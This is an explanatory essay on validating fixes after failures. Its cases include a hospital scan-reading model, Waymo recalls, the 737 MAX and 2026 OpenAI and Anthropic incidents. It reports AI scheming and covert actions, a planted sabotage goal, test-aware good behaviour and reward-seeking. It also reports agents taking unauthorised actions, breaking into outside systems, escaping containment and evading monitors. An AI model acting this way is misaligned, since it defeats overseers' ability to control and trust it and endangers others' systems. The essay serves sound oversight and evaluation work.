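OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work mainly intended to reduce scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. To check whether the training generalised, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments. According to OpenAI, different researchers built these environments independently, with different methods and for different uses.

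The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Apollo Research examined the remaining failures. In some, the model acted covertly without considering the rules, and in others it did so despite considering them. In very rare cases, it invented a rule or badly misrepresented one.

The researchers also trained a version of o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the repair training. This largely suppressed the goal, but further testing found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. Planting a fault this way is a useful check on a repair method because testers know exactly what the repair has to remove.

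Another possible explanation for the measured fall in covert actions is that the models behaved better because they thought they were being tested. The share of runs in which they wrote this in their reasoning rose after the repair, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. To find out whether such thoughts affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Removing remarks about testing made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them less common.

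Stated awareness can't explain most of the fall. Even if every o3 run with stated awareness would otherwise have ended in a covert action, the rate after training would have been about 4.9%, still well below 13%. This calculation assumes both percentages cover the same tests. It also leaves out unstated awareness, which the researchers could not count.

OpenAI also tested the repair on conversations representative of real use, where deception might mean claiming to have fixed a user's code without doing so. The deception rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, though OpenAI measured it differently here, so these figures are not directly comparable with the others. The company doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. The models may have been less likely to suspect a test, and false claims about finished work may also be a different failure that the repair addressed less well.

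Later evidence makes the first explanation harder to dismiss. According to Apollo Research's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026) found that production reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, increases reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes its grader rewards, so it may do better in a test than in use if it can tell them apart. The problem can also arise without an attempted safety repair. In a 2025 comparison of two versions from a training run aimed only at capabilities, stated awareness of testing rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

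Testers can rule out some of the ways a model might recognize a test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have learned about it during that training. They could still have noticed that the situation looked artificial. To reduce that risk, testers can base scenarios on records of real use and compare the results with those from invented scenarios. Where a model's reasoning is visible, they can compare how often it mentions testing before and after the repair. A large increase is a reason to distrust a fall in the failure rate, although the absence of such remarks proves little.

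### Simulation and real trials

Test conditions can differ from real use even though the hospital's scan reader cannot detect that it is being tested. For example, blur added by software may not look like blur caused by a patient moving. Testers should compare the model's error rates on artificially blurred scans and really blurred ones before they use the artificial scans in large numbers.

Developers of driverless cars face the same problem on a larger scale. They can simulate thousands of dangerous encounters without putting anyone at risk, but a simulator contains only what its designers put into it. It may lack glare, a dirty lens or the remote assistants who advise the cars, and its pedestrians may be more predictable than real ones.

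Engineers can instead replay sensor data from real drives. This makes the images realistic, but the other road users repeat what they did during the original drive. If the repaired software brakes earlier than the old software did, the driver behind does not respond, and the engineers can't tell whether that driver would have stopped in time.

To find out how far to trust a simulator, engineers have to run the same encounters in simulation and in reality. They need to compare the results encounter by encounter, because the overall failure rates can match even when the individual results don't. Suppose the car fails four of 40 school-bus encounters staged on a closed track, and the simulator also shows four failures, but in different encounters. Both failure rates are 10%, but the simulator has missed every real failure and produced four false ones. Engineers should repeat the comparison after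 the repair, because the new software may drive in ways they never checked the simulator against.

Even track tests are more predictable than real streets, since the staff know what is about to happen and usually work in good conditions. Records from real driving are a better standard for common situations. There may be few records of rare and dangerous ones, in which case engineers have to rely more on simulation and accept greater uncertainty.

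### Comparisons to require in the plan

The plan should require testers to run the old and new systems on the same cases. This takes no extra work from the hospital's radiologists, because one check of a scan is enough to score both models. Testers should separately count the cases that only the new system gets right (positive flips) and those that only the old system gets right (negative flips), both inside and outside the failure class, and sort the negative flips by severity.

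Testers should also compare the new model's results on known cases and held-out variants. The hospital's 400 known cases are all scans that the old model misread, so they are harder than a random sample of portable scans. A fair comparison would therefore use only the held-out scans that the old model also misreads, which would be about 91 of 456. Suppose the new model reads 392 of the 400 known scans correctly (98%) but only 73 of those 91 (80%). The gap would suggest that the repair is partly specific to the known cases. The 18 scans it still misreads would alone give an error rate of 3.9% across all 456 held-out scans, almost twice the hospital's 2% limit.

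Finally, the plan should compare test results with results in the field. The hospital can have the model read new portable scans in the background while radiologists still make the diagnoses. If the model misread 3 of 456 scans in the test (0.7%) but misreads 6 of the 167 that arrive in the next month (3.6%), the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital should keep sending portable scans to radiologists while it looks for the cause, which might be a new machine, a change in the patients or an unrepresentative test set.

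## The validation report and the decision to rely on the system again

The people who decide whether the hospital's doctors can rely on the model again probably saw none of the tests. They may be the medical director, the head of radiology and a board member. They have to work from the validation report, so its author must explain why readings of a few hundred past scans justify relying on the model for future ones.

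### What the report contains

Suppose the planners set the hardest portable scans apart from the rest. These are the blurred scans of patients lying flat with tubes in place, about 300 a year. Testers checked 44 of them, 456 of the other portable scans, and 150 ordinary scans on which the old and new models disagreed. The main entries in the report might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
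| Claim | The model misreads fewer than 2% of portable scans outside the hardest group, and the repair has done no unacceptable harm elsewhere |
| Class and conditions | Portable scans from after the end of training, one per patient, with the hardest group in a separate sample |
| Acceptance criteria, with the date of approval | At most 4 mistakes in 456; none in the 44 hardest; at most 600 more misread ordinary scans a year |
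| Results | 3 mistakes in 456; 2 in 44; about 280 more misread ordinary scans a year (95% interval roughly 60 to 500) |
| Remaining failures | The five misread portable scans, with what the model missed in each |
| Regressions | 90 among the 150 disagreements, or about 840 a year; none hid a life-threatening condition |
| Version | The model file, its settings and the programs that prepare the images |
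| Limits on use | Radiologists keep reading the hardest group |
| Remaining risk accepted by | The medical director, with name and date |

Counts matter because a percentage alone doesn't show the sample size. Three mistakes in 456 and one in 152 are both error rates of 0.7%, but with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 1.7% in the first case and below about 3.1% in the second. Even finding no life-threatening regressions among 150 disagreements is compatible with a rate of up to 2%, or 28 of the 1,400 scans a year on which the models disagree.

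The model failed the test on the hardest scans. It made two errors in 44 scans, and the rule allowed none in a sample of that size, though it would have allowed one in 46. The observed error rate of 4.5% is well below the hospital's 10% limit for this group, but the true rate could be almost 14%. If the hospital relaxed the rule after seeing the result, the rule would no longer protect anyone, so the report records the failure and the hospital doesn't use the model for those scans.

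The report should also list any earlier versions that failed, since repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

Identifying the version takes more than a product name. The hospital can record a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file does. For a chatbot, the version also includes the system prompt and any program that monitors or filters the answers. Developers can change these overnight, as OpenAI did when it tried to curb GPT-4o's flattery.

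### From results to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. British regulators made offshore oil operators write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The hospital's overall claim might be that doctors can rely on this version for every scan outside the hardest group. That claim rests on five smaller ones:

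| Claim | Argument | Evidence | How the link could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure class is wide enough | Scans with the weakness share features that the hospital can identify | A year of records, tests on other patients lying flat, and open search | The weakness has another cause that nobody recorded |
| The class error rate is below 2% | A random sample represents future scans | 3 mistakes in 456 | The developer had seen some of the scans, or next winter's patients differ |
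| The hardest scans go to radiologists | Radiographers can recognise them | In a trial, radiographers picked out 95 of 100 | Radiographers miss more of them at night |
| The regressions are acceptable | Every regression changes the model's yes-or-no answer | 150 disagreements checked and sorted by severity | Serious regressions are too rare to appear in the sample |
| The tested version is the one in use | Identical files have identical hashes | The hospital compares the hashes at installation | Another program alters the images before the model reads them |

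Writing out the argument shows which assumptions need separate evidence. The third claim, for example, is about radiographers, so no test of the model can support it. If radiographers miss 5% of the 300 hardest scans each year, 15 reach the model. Even at an error rate of 14%, the model would misread about two of those, so the hospital can tolerate some mistakes in the sorting.

Small doubts about individual claims add up, however. If each of the five claims has a 95% chance of being true and the chances are independent, the probability that all five are true is 77%. Without assuming independence, it could be as low as 75%. A false claim removes part of the reason for believing that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

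The main objection to assurance cases is that people write them to defend a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. The last column of the table is a partial remedy, provided someone with no stake in the model fills it in and the hospital investigates each entry.

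AI developers have only begun to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

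### Making the decision

A model can meet its acceptance criteria and still not be the hospital's best choice. Under the restriction, radiologists read every portable scan and the old model reads the ordinary ones. If the new model took over every scan outside the hardest group, radiologists would have 1,700 fewer scans to read each year, saving about 280 to 425 hours at 10 to 15 minutes per scan. The new model would misread about 11 of those scans, which the hospital should compare with the number its radiologists misread. It would also misread about 280 more ordinary scans than the old model does.

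The hospital knows which machine took each scan, so it could avoid those extra mistakes by keeping the old model for ordinary scans and using the new one only for portable ones. Staff would then have to maintain two models, and the old one would still do badly on ordinary scans of patients lying flat unless those scans went elsewhere.

Someone has to accept the remaining risk, and it should not be the developer, who gains from the sale and is not exposed to the harm. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard requires an authority of suitable rank to accept known risks before anyone is exposed to them. For serious and high risks, a user representative must also formally agree. At the hospital, the intensive-care doctors could represent the users, since their patients need most of the portable scans.

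AI companies mostly make such decisions internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, involving an internal group and a committee of the board. A board committee can overrule staff who want to proceed, but it still answers to the company that benefits from proceeding.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

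Three accounts from the summer and autumn of 2026 show how much of this information developers publish when they resume work after a failure. The accounts cover internal training, testing and use, not products returning to customers, but the companies had to make the same kind of decision.

On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model had taken kinds of unauthorised action that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can stop it.

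OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying what it called "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

This account describes the class of failure well and includes some of the failures that remained, which many companies would have left out. But it gives no counts or rates, which matter a lot when the test set is small. Even if the safeguards had caught every unwanted action in ten independent replays, they could still miss up to 26% of such actions. After 50 replays, the figure would be 6%. OpenAI also notes that the model might not repeat the same action in a replay, so readers would need to know in how many replays it attempted an unwanted action. The replays also covered only known cases, and a monitor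 that catches those may miss new ones.

The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated the case by what happened, "low" is fair. Under the older military definition, which was based on the worst credible mishap, the rating would depend on what else was running on the machine. OpenAI has since kept adjusting the monitoring to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the replay results may not fully apply to the current version. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is useful evidence, but it would be stronger if the company had also reported the number of sessions.

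A related case shows the danger of resuming work after a narrow repair. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to its technical account, OpenAI had resumed evaluations early that month after a narrow fix to an earlier problem, before addressing the problem's wider implications.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) is more specific about what resumed. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, in an outside evaluator's environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic paused such tests and its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. By the end of August, internal and external security tests had resumed with new safeguards, and so had most of the training. Some high-risk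 environments were still awaiting human review, and others were awaiting an improved version of the program that detects escape attempts.

Anthropic restarted the tests before it finished investigating why the models behaved as they did. That can be reasonable if the claim is only that the models can no longer reach outside systems, just as the hospital can use the old model on ordinary scans without repairing it for portable ones. It would not support a claim that the models no longer try to reach outside systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and said it had added tests that directly target the observed behaviour.

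According to the August account, Anthropic also tested its belief that flawed training environments, in which a model can earn rewards by cheating, had contributed to the incidents. It gave a model extra training on 80 such environments. In simulations, the model then behaved worse than it had before the extra training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that the flaws can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic does not think they were the only cause.

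In the spring, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and reinstated those only after repair. Even so, it acknowledged that staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. An assurance case has to include this human review step. If a monitor flags 90% of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those warnings, the company catches only 72% of them.

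In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another incident. One of them had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes how the company strengthened its containment and had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found previously unknown weaknesses, OpenAI repaired them, and the company resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, the news agency ANI reports.

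This test was much closer to worst credible conditions than the July replay, because capable attackers were looking for new ways out. In the statement that ANI quotes, OpenAI reported only that its agents had found no easy way to get online without the monitors detecting it. There may still be difficult routes, or routes that the monitors would detect, perhaps too late. The result also depends on how capable the attacking agents were and how long they tried, so OpenAI would need to repeat the test with each stronger model.

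OpenAI reduced its dependence on that result by limiting what the models can do. They now train on simulated sites and stored copies of web pages. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company will keep the models off the live internet until its safeguards improve enough to justify wider access.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

The public record is much fuller for the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020.

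The FAA set out its conditions in an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to owners and operators. They had to install software that compares two sensors, activates MCAS only once per event, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. They also had to reroute some wiring, correct a warning display, adopt new emergency procedures, test the sensors on every aircraft, and test-fly each one before it carried passengers. The FAA separately required new pilot training, including simulator sessions.

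Boeing did much of the testing, but FAA pilots and engineers flew the certification flights over three days in mid-2020. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union joined the FAA in evaluating the new procedures with airline crews. The European regulator also made its own test flights and kept its ban until January 2021.

The FAA published a draft of the directive in August 2020 with a preliminary summary of its technical review, and gave the public 45 days to comment. In the final version, it responded to the comments and explained which requirements it had changed. However, people outside the FAA and Boeing could not check everything. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, sued for Boeing's underlying technical documents, and in 2023 a US appeals court ruled that the FAA could withhold them as confidential business information.

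Unlike the hospital, the engineers could identify the faulty logic, change it, and explain why one bad sensor could no longer have the same effect. The flights then tested an explanation that people could inspect. Nobody can inspect a retrained model's reasoning in the same way, so its assurance case depends much more on sampling, and missing counts weaken it more. An AI developer can argue more like an aircraft engineer when the repair is a barrier around the model, such as cutting its network connection.

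Even this process covered only the failures it was designed for. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a fault unrelated to MCAS and outside the scope of the return-to-service review.

### What the law requires

In the United States, software that reads medical scans is normally a medical device, and its manufacturer must follow the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) quality rules. Since 2 February 2026, those rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. After a failure, the manufacturer must determine the cause, take corrective action without undue delay, and verify that the action does not reduce the device's safety or performance. It must then review whether the action worked and keep records. These duties match two of the claims in a validation after a failure, that the class is repaired and that nothing else important has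 broken. However, the standard sets no sample size or confidence level, so a manufacturer could meet it with much weaker evidence than the hospital wants.

A manufacturer that reduces a health risk by correcting devices already in use generally has to tell the FDA within ten working days. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer also needs new clearance, unless the FDA has approved a plan for such changes in advance. The hospital must also report separately when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

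The European Union's AI Act contains similar duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and inform the organisations using it. Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days, or ten if someone has died. They must then investigate and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The hospital should adopt that rule even outside the EU, because it needs the old model to measure both the repair and any regressions.

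These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The incident-reporting article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but since it covers only high-risk systems, it should take effect in practice on the same dates. Most incidents with AI medical devices will still fall under the EU's medical-device rules, which already require reports and corrective action.

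Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. It is less clear how far the duty applies to models that a developer has never released.

### Who should check the evidence

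Developers have good reasons to assess their own repairs. They know the system best, can examine versions that nobody else may see, and can start the same day. Outside evaluators have much less time. After the Hugging Face attack, three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI.

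But developers also want to resume, and they can overlook what they aren't looking for. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest of the company's incidents had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic found it through a review that began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

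A short outside review can find several flaws in a system. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its internal monitoring. The researchers found new vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, the day after OpenAI's post about restoring access, so the flaws may have affected safeguards that the company was then relying on.

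OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports both these fixes and the October resumption, which makes them easy to confuse. The fixes came from the summer review, not the September pause. They may well work, but until someone outside OpenAI tests them, the company's statement is the only evidence that they do.

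The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's original certification work to Boeing. In October 2019 an international panel commissioned by the FAA found that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Reviewers' access and expertise therefore matter as much as who employs them.

Reviewers can also check an argument without repeating the tests. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's analysis of one of its training mistakes and mostly agrees with it. The review argues that companies should be accountable to outsiders for whether their evidence supports their claims about risk. Reviewers can spot a count reported without its total, or a claim that is broader than the tests support. Government institutes can also test the safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic credits the American and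 British institutes with materially improving the security of its systems.

The hospital could add some independent checking with little effort. Suppose the developer's staff scored the 456 readings and wrongly marked ten mistakes as correct, which would turn a clear failure into a pass. A radiologist from another hospital who rechecked a random 100 of the readings marked correct would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The recheck would take 17 to 25 hours. Independent people should also choose the scans, because nobody can tell from rechecking the scores whether difficult cases were left out.

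### How much to publish

Security is a valid reason to withhold some details. A precise description of how a model got past a safeguard could help attackers, or help another model do the same if the description appeared in its training data. Publishing the held-out tests would also make them unusable as held-out tests in the future.

Most of a validation report carries little of that risk. The number of tests, the acceptance criteria, the number and severity of the remaining failures, and the limits on use do not show how to defeat the system. An attacker might learn something about the odds from a catch rate, but people who depend on the system would learn much more. OpenAI could probably have stated how many situations it replayed in July without helping anyone misuse the model. Waymo's recall report on its school-bus defect also left out the validation tests.

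If details are sensitive, a developer can give the full report to an outside reviewer and publish a summary. METR and Redwood Research did this in their pilot at OpenAI, giving the company 61 pages and the public a broad overview. But OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers had no right to disclose what it had removed. Readers therefore can't tell whether an omission would have changed their view.

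METR handled redactions better in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted otherwise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, includes a similar statement. Such statements reveal none of the developer's secrets and let readers rely on the reviewer's judgement about what is missing.

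Developers can also publish details of a flaw once it has been fixed. While testing its containment before resuming training, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. It reported the flaw, and Brotli's maintainers have released corrected versions and a public record of the problem. People who run the software need that information to update it, so keeping the flaw secret would have left them exposed.

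## Returning in stages and watching for recurrence

Once the medical director accepts the remaining risk, the hospital can return the model to use in stages instead of giving it every permitted scan on the first day. Each stage yields evidence that the tests could not, and the hospital can stop before more patients depend on the model.

### The stages

| Stage | What the hospital learns | Reason to stop or go back |
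|---|---|---|
| The model reads new scans, but nobody acts on its readings | The error rate on current patients and machines | More mistakes than the acceptance criterion allows |
| Doctors see the readings, and a radiologist checks every one | How doctors use the readings, and how many mistakes the check catches | Radiologists miss mistakes that they would have caught alone |
| The model works unchecked in narrower conditions, such as daytime chest scans | Whether staff can keep other scans away from it | A serious mistake, or excluded scans reaching the model |
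| The model works unchecked for a small share of users, such as one ward | Problems that depend on local staff and equipment | More harm than on comparable wards without the model |
| Full use | Rare failures and gradual changes | A stop rule fixed in advance |

Running the model in the background adds little work because radiologists already read those scans. About 140 portable scans a month fall outside the hardest group, so repeating the 149-scan test would take about a month. The hospital can learn how doctors respond to the model's readings only by showing them the readings. At that stage, the radiologist who checks the model should record a diagnosis before looking at the model's. Otherwise the two may agree only because the radiologist followed the model.

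Limiting a system to a small share of users reduces the harm but can also make failures slower to appear. A ward with a tenth of those scans would produce 14 a month, and a model at the 2% limit would misread one about every three and a half months. At a company like OpenAI, which restored limited access to its long-running model in July 2026, even a small share can be a large number of people. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was five million people, enough to reveal many failures within hours but also for many people to be hurt.

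Operators can combine stages or change their order. They may also have to keep a system in narrower conditions because the repair isn't ready, as Waymo did twice in 2026.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to keep cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and said it was still developing the final remedy. In its reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing the remedy.

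The weather limits could protect the cars only if Waymo knew when roads were likely to flood. On 20 May a sudden storm hit Atlanta, and an empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes another car that got stuck three times with a newspaper employee aboard, the first time in a flooded church car park. The car park failure lay outside the defect in the filing, which concerned faster roads. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as a burst water main. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo had suspended service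 in six cities by 25 May.

Waymo had more warning of a storm in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November. It reduced its fleet beforehand and paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars still caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. It is unclear whether Waymo had installed a final remedy by then, so the incident could reflect a weakness in the repair or only in the weather limits.

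The hospital's restriction on the hardest scans is similar to Waymo's weather limits, because it works only if radiographers recognise those scans in time.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo did install a full remedy for its other recall, but similar incidents followed. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. The filing doesn't list the cities this covered. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo found that they had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

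This time Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the root causes. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

Waymo resumed carrying passengers on freeways on 29 July. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the company started in Phoenix and planned to add San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that it began with approved riders from an interest list. Waymo therefore limited both the conditions and the number of users.

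Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to later recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or injury. On 10 November, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, The Straits Times reports.

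The June filing lists 13 incidents in 38 days, and the later documents count 11 in 40 days. These counts are similar, but they are only a rough measure of improvement because the June filing mentions other events that it does not count, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The fleet may also have encountered many more closures in the autumn. If it encountered ten times as many, the failure rate per closure fell by about 90%. Calculating the actual change would require the number of closures encountered in each period, which neither set of counts includes.

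### How long to watch

A quiet period after a repair is reassuring only if failures would otherwise have been likely. Suppose failures came at a steady rate of six a month, close to the rate of Waymo's closed-lane incidents in October. If they occur independently, the chance of seeing none is:

P(no failures) = e^(−rate × time)

In two weeks, or roughly half a month, one would expect three failures. The chance of none is e^(−3), or about 5%, even if the repair changed nothing. Two quiet weeks are therefore just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen at all. Showing a larger fall takes longer:

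| Rate the operator wants to rule out | Failure-free time needed |
|---|---|
| 6 a month (no change) | 2 weeks |
| 3 a month (half) | 1 month |
| 0.6 a month (a tenth) | 5 months |
| 0.06 a month (a hundredth) | About 4 years |

These times apply only if the system meets the difficult situation as often as before. If the operator lets only a tenth of the cars back onto freeways, a five-month watch takes 50 months. A plan that allows one failure needs about eight months at full exposure to show a tenfold fall, and the operator has to choose that plan before the watch begins.

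Failures often come in groups. Five of Waymo's six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, all seven Bay Area incidents on another, and three of the November incidents on a third. Cars that meet the same misleading row of cones are likely to make the same mistake. If six failures a month arrive as two groups of three, the chance of two weeks without a failure is 37%, compared with 5% if they occur independently. The operator should therefore count each group as one event when deciding how long to watch.

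### When silence proves little

The number of failures an operator hears about depends on more than how often the system fails:

expected reports = encounters × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose a fleet of cars encounters 1,000 difficult situations a month and fails in 2% of them. If people notice 60% of the failures and report half of those, the operator receives six reports a month. If the number of difficult situations, the share of failures noticed and the share of those reported all halve, reports fall eightfold to 0.75 a month, even though the cars still fail in 2% of difficult situations.

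Each of these changes is likely after a repair. Encounters fall when the operator restricts the system or the weather is dry. While Waymo kept its cars off freeways, the absence of closed-lane incidents was not evidence of whether the new software worked. Detection weakens when the engineers who were examining every suspicious case move on to other work. People also stop reporting if they believe someone has fixed the problem, or if nobody answered their last complaint.

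A change in the rules can also make failures seem more common. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the state's new regulations let police cite the companies that own driverless cars for traffic violations. Citations may therefore rise even if the cars drive no worse. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* reports that some provisions took effect immediately and others follow over several months. Anyone comparing citations before and after a repair needs to check which rules applied in each period.

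Complaints and citations usually undercount failures because someone has to see the failure, recognise it and report it. A California State Assembly document quotes an assessment that the reported cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly were probably a fraction of the total. Most reports concerned late-night hours, when few people were about, and many witnesses would not think to call the emergency services. Federal data also have gaps. At the time of the June recall, they showed four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways, none in a construction zone, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Waymo's own filing lists six construction-zone cases there. Federal reporting mainly covers crashes, so a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything may never appear in the data.

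The hospital should therefore look for mistakes itself instead of waiting for another missed diagnosis. For example, a radiologist could reread 30 randomly chosen portable scans each month, which would take five to seven and a half hours. If the 20% error rate returned, the sample would contain six misread scans on average and almost certainly at least one.

### Stop rules

A stop rule states in advance which results will make the operator restrict or suspend the system. Without one, staff can find a reason to continue after every failure, especially if each failure looks slightly different from the last.

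Stopping at the first failure would also stop most good repairs. The table compares three rules for failures that used to occur six times a month, assuming the failures are independent.

| Stop after | Chance of stopping in the first month if nothing has changed | Chance of stopping within five months if the rate has fallen tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 99.8% | 95% |
| 2 failures in a calendar month | 98% | 48% |
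| 3 failures in a calendar month | 94% | 11% |

Waiting for three failures is reasonable only when each one does little harm. A single near miss with a construction worker should be enough to trigger a stop. Waymo has not published its threshold for closed lanes. Under the three-failure rule, it would have stopped freeway driving by 6 November, because at least three of the eight incidents in October and early November must have happened in the same month. That would have prevented the three incidents on 9 November.

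The hospital could stop if it finds two mistakes in its monthly sample of 30 scans. If the error rate returned to 20%, this rule would trigger in the first month about 99% of the time. At the 0.7% seen in the test, it would trigger by chance in about 2% of months, or roughly once in four years. The rule would be much slower to catch a partial relapse, since at an error rate of 5% it would trigger in only about 45% of months.

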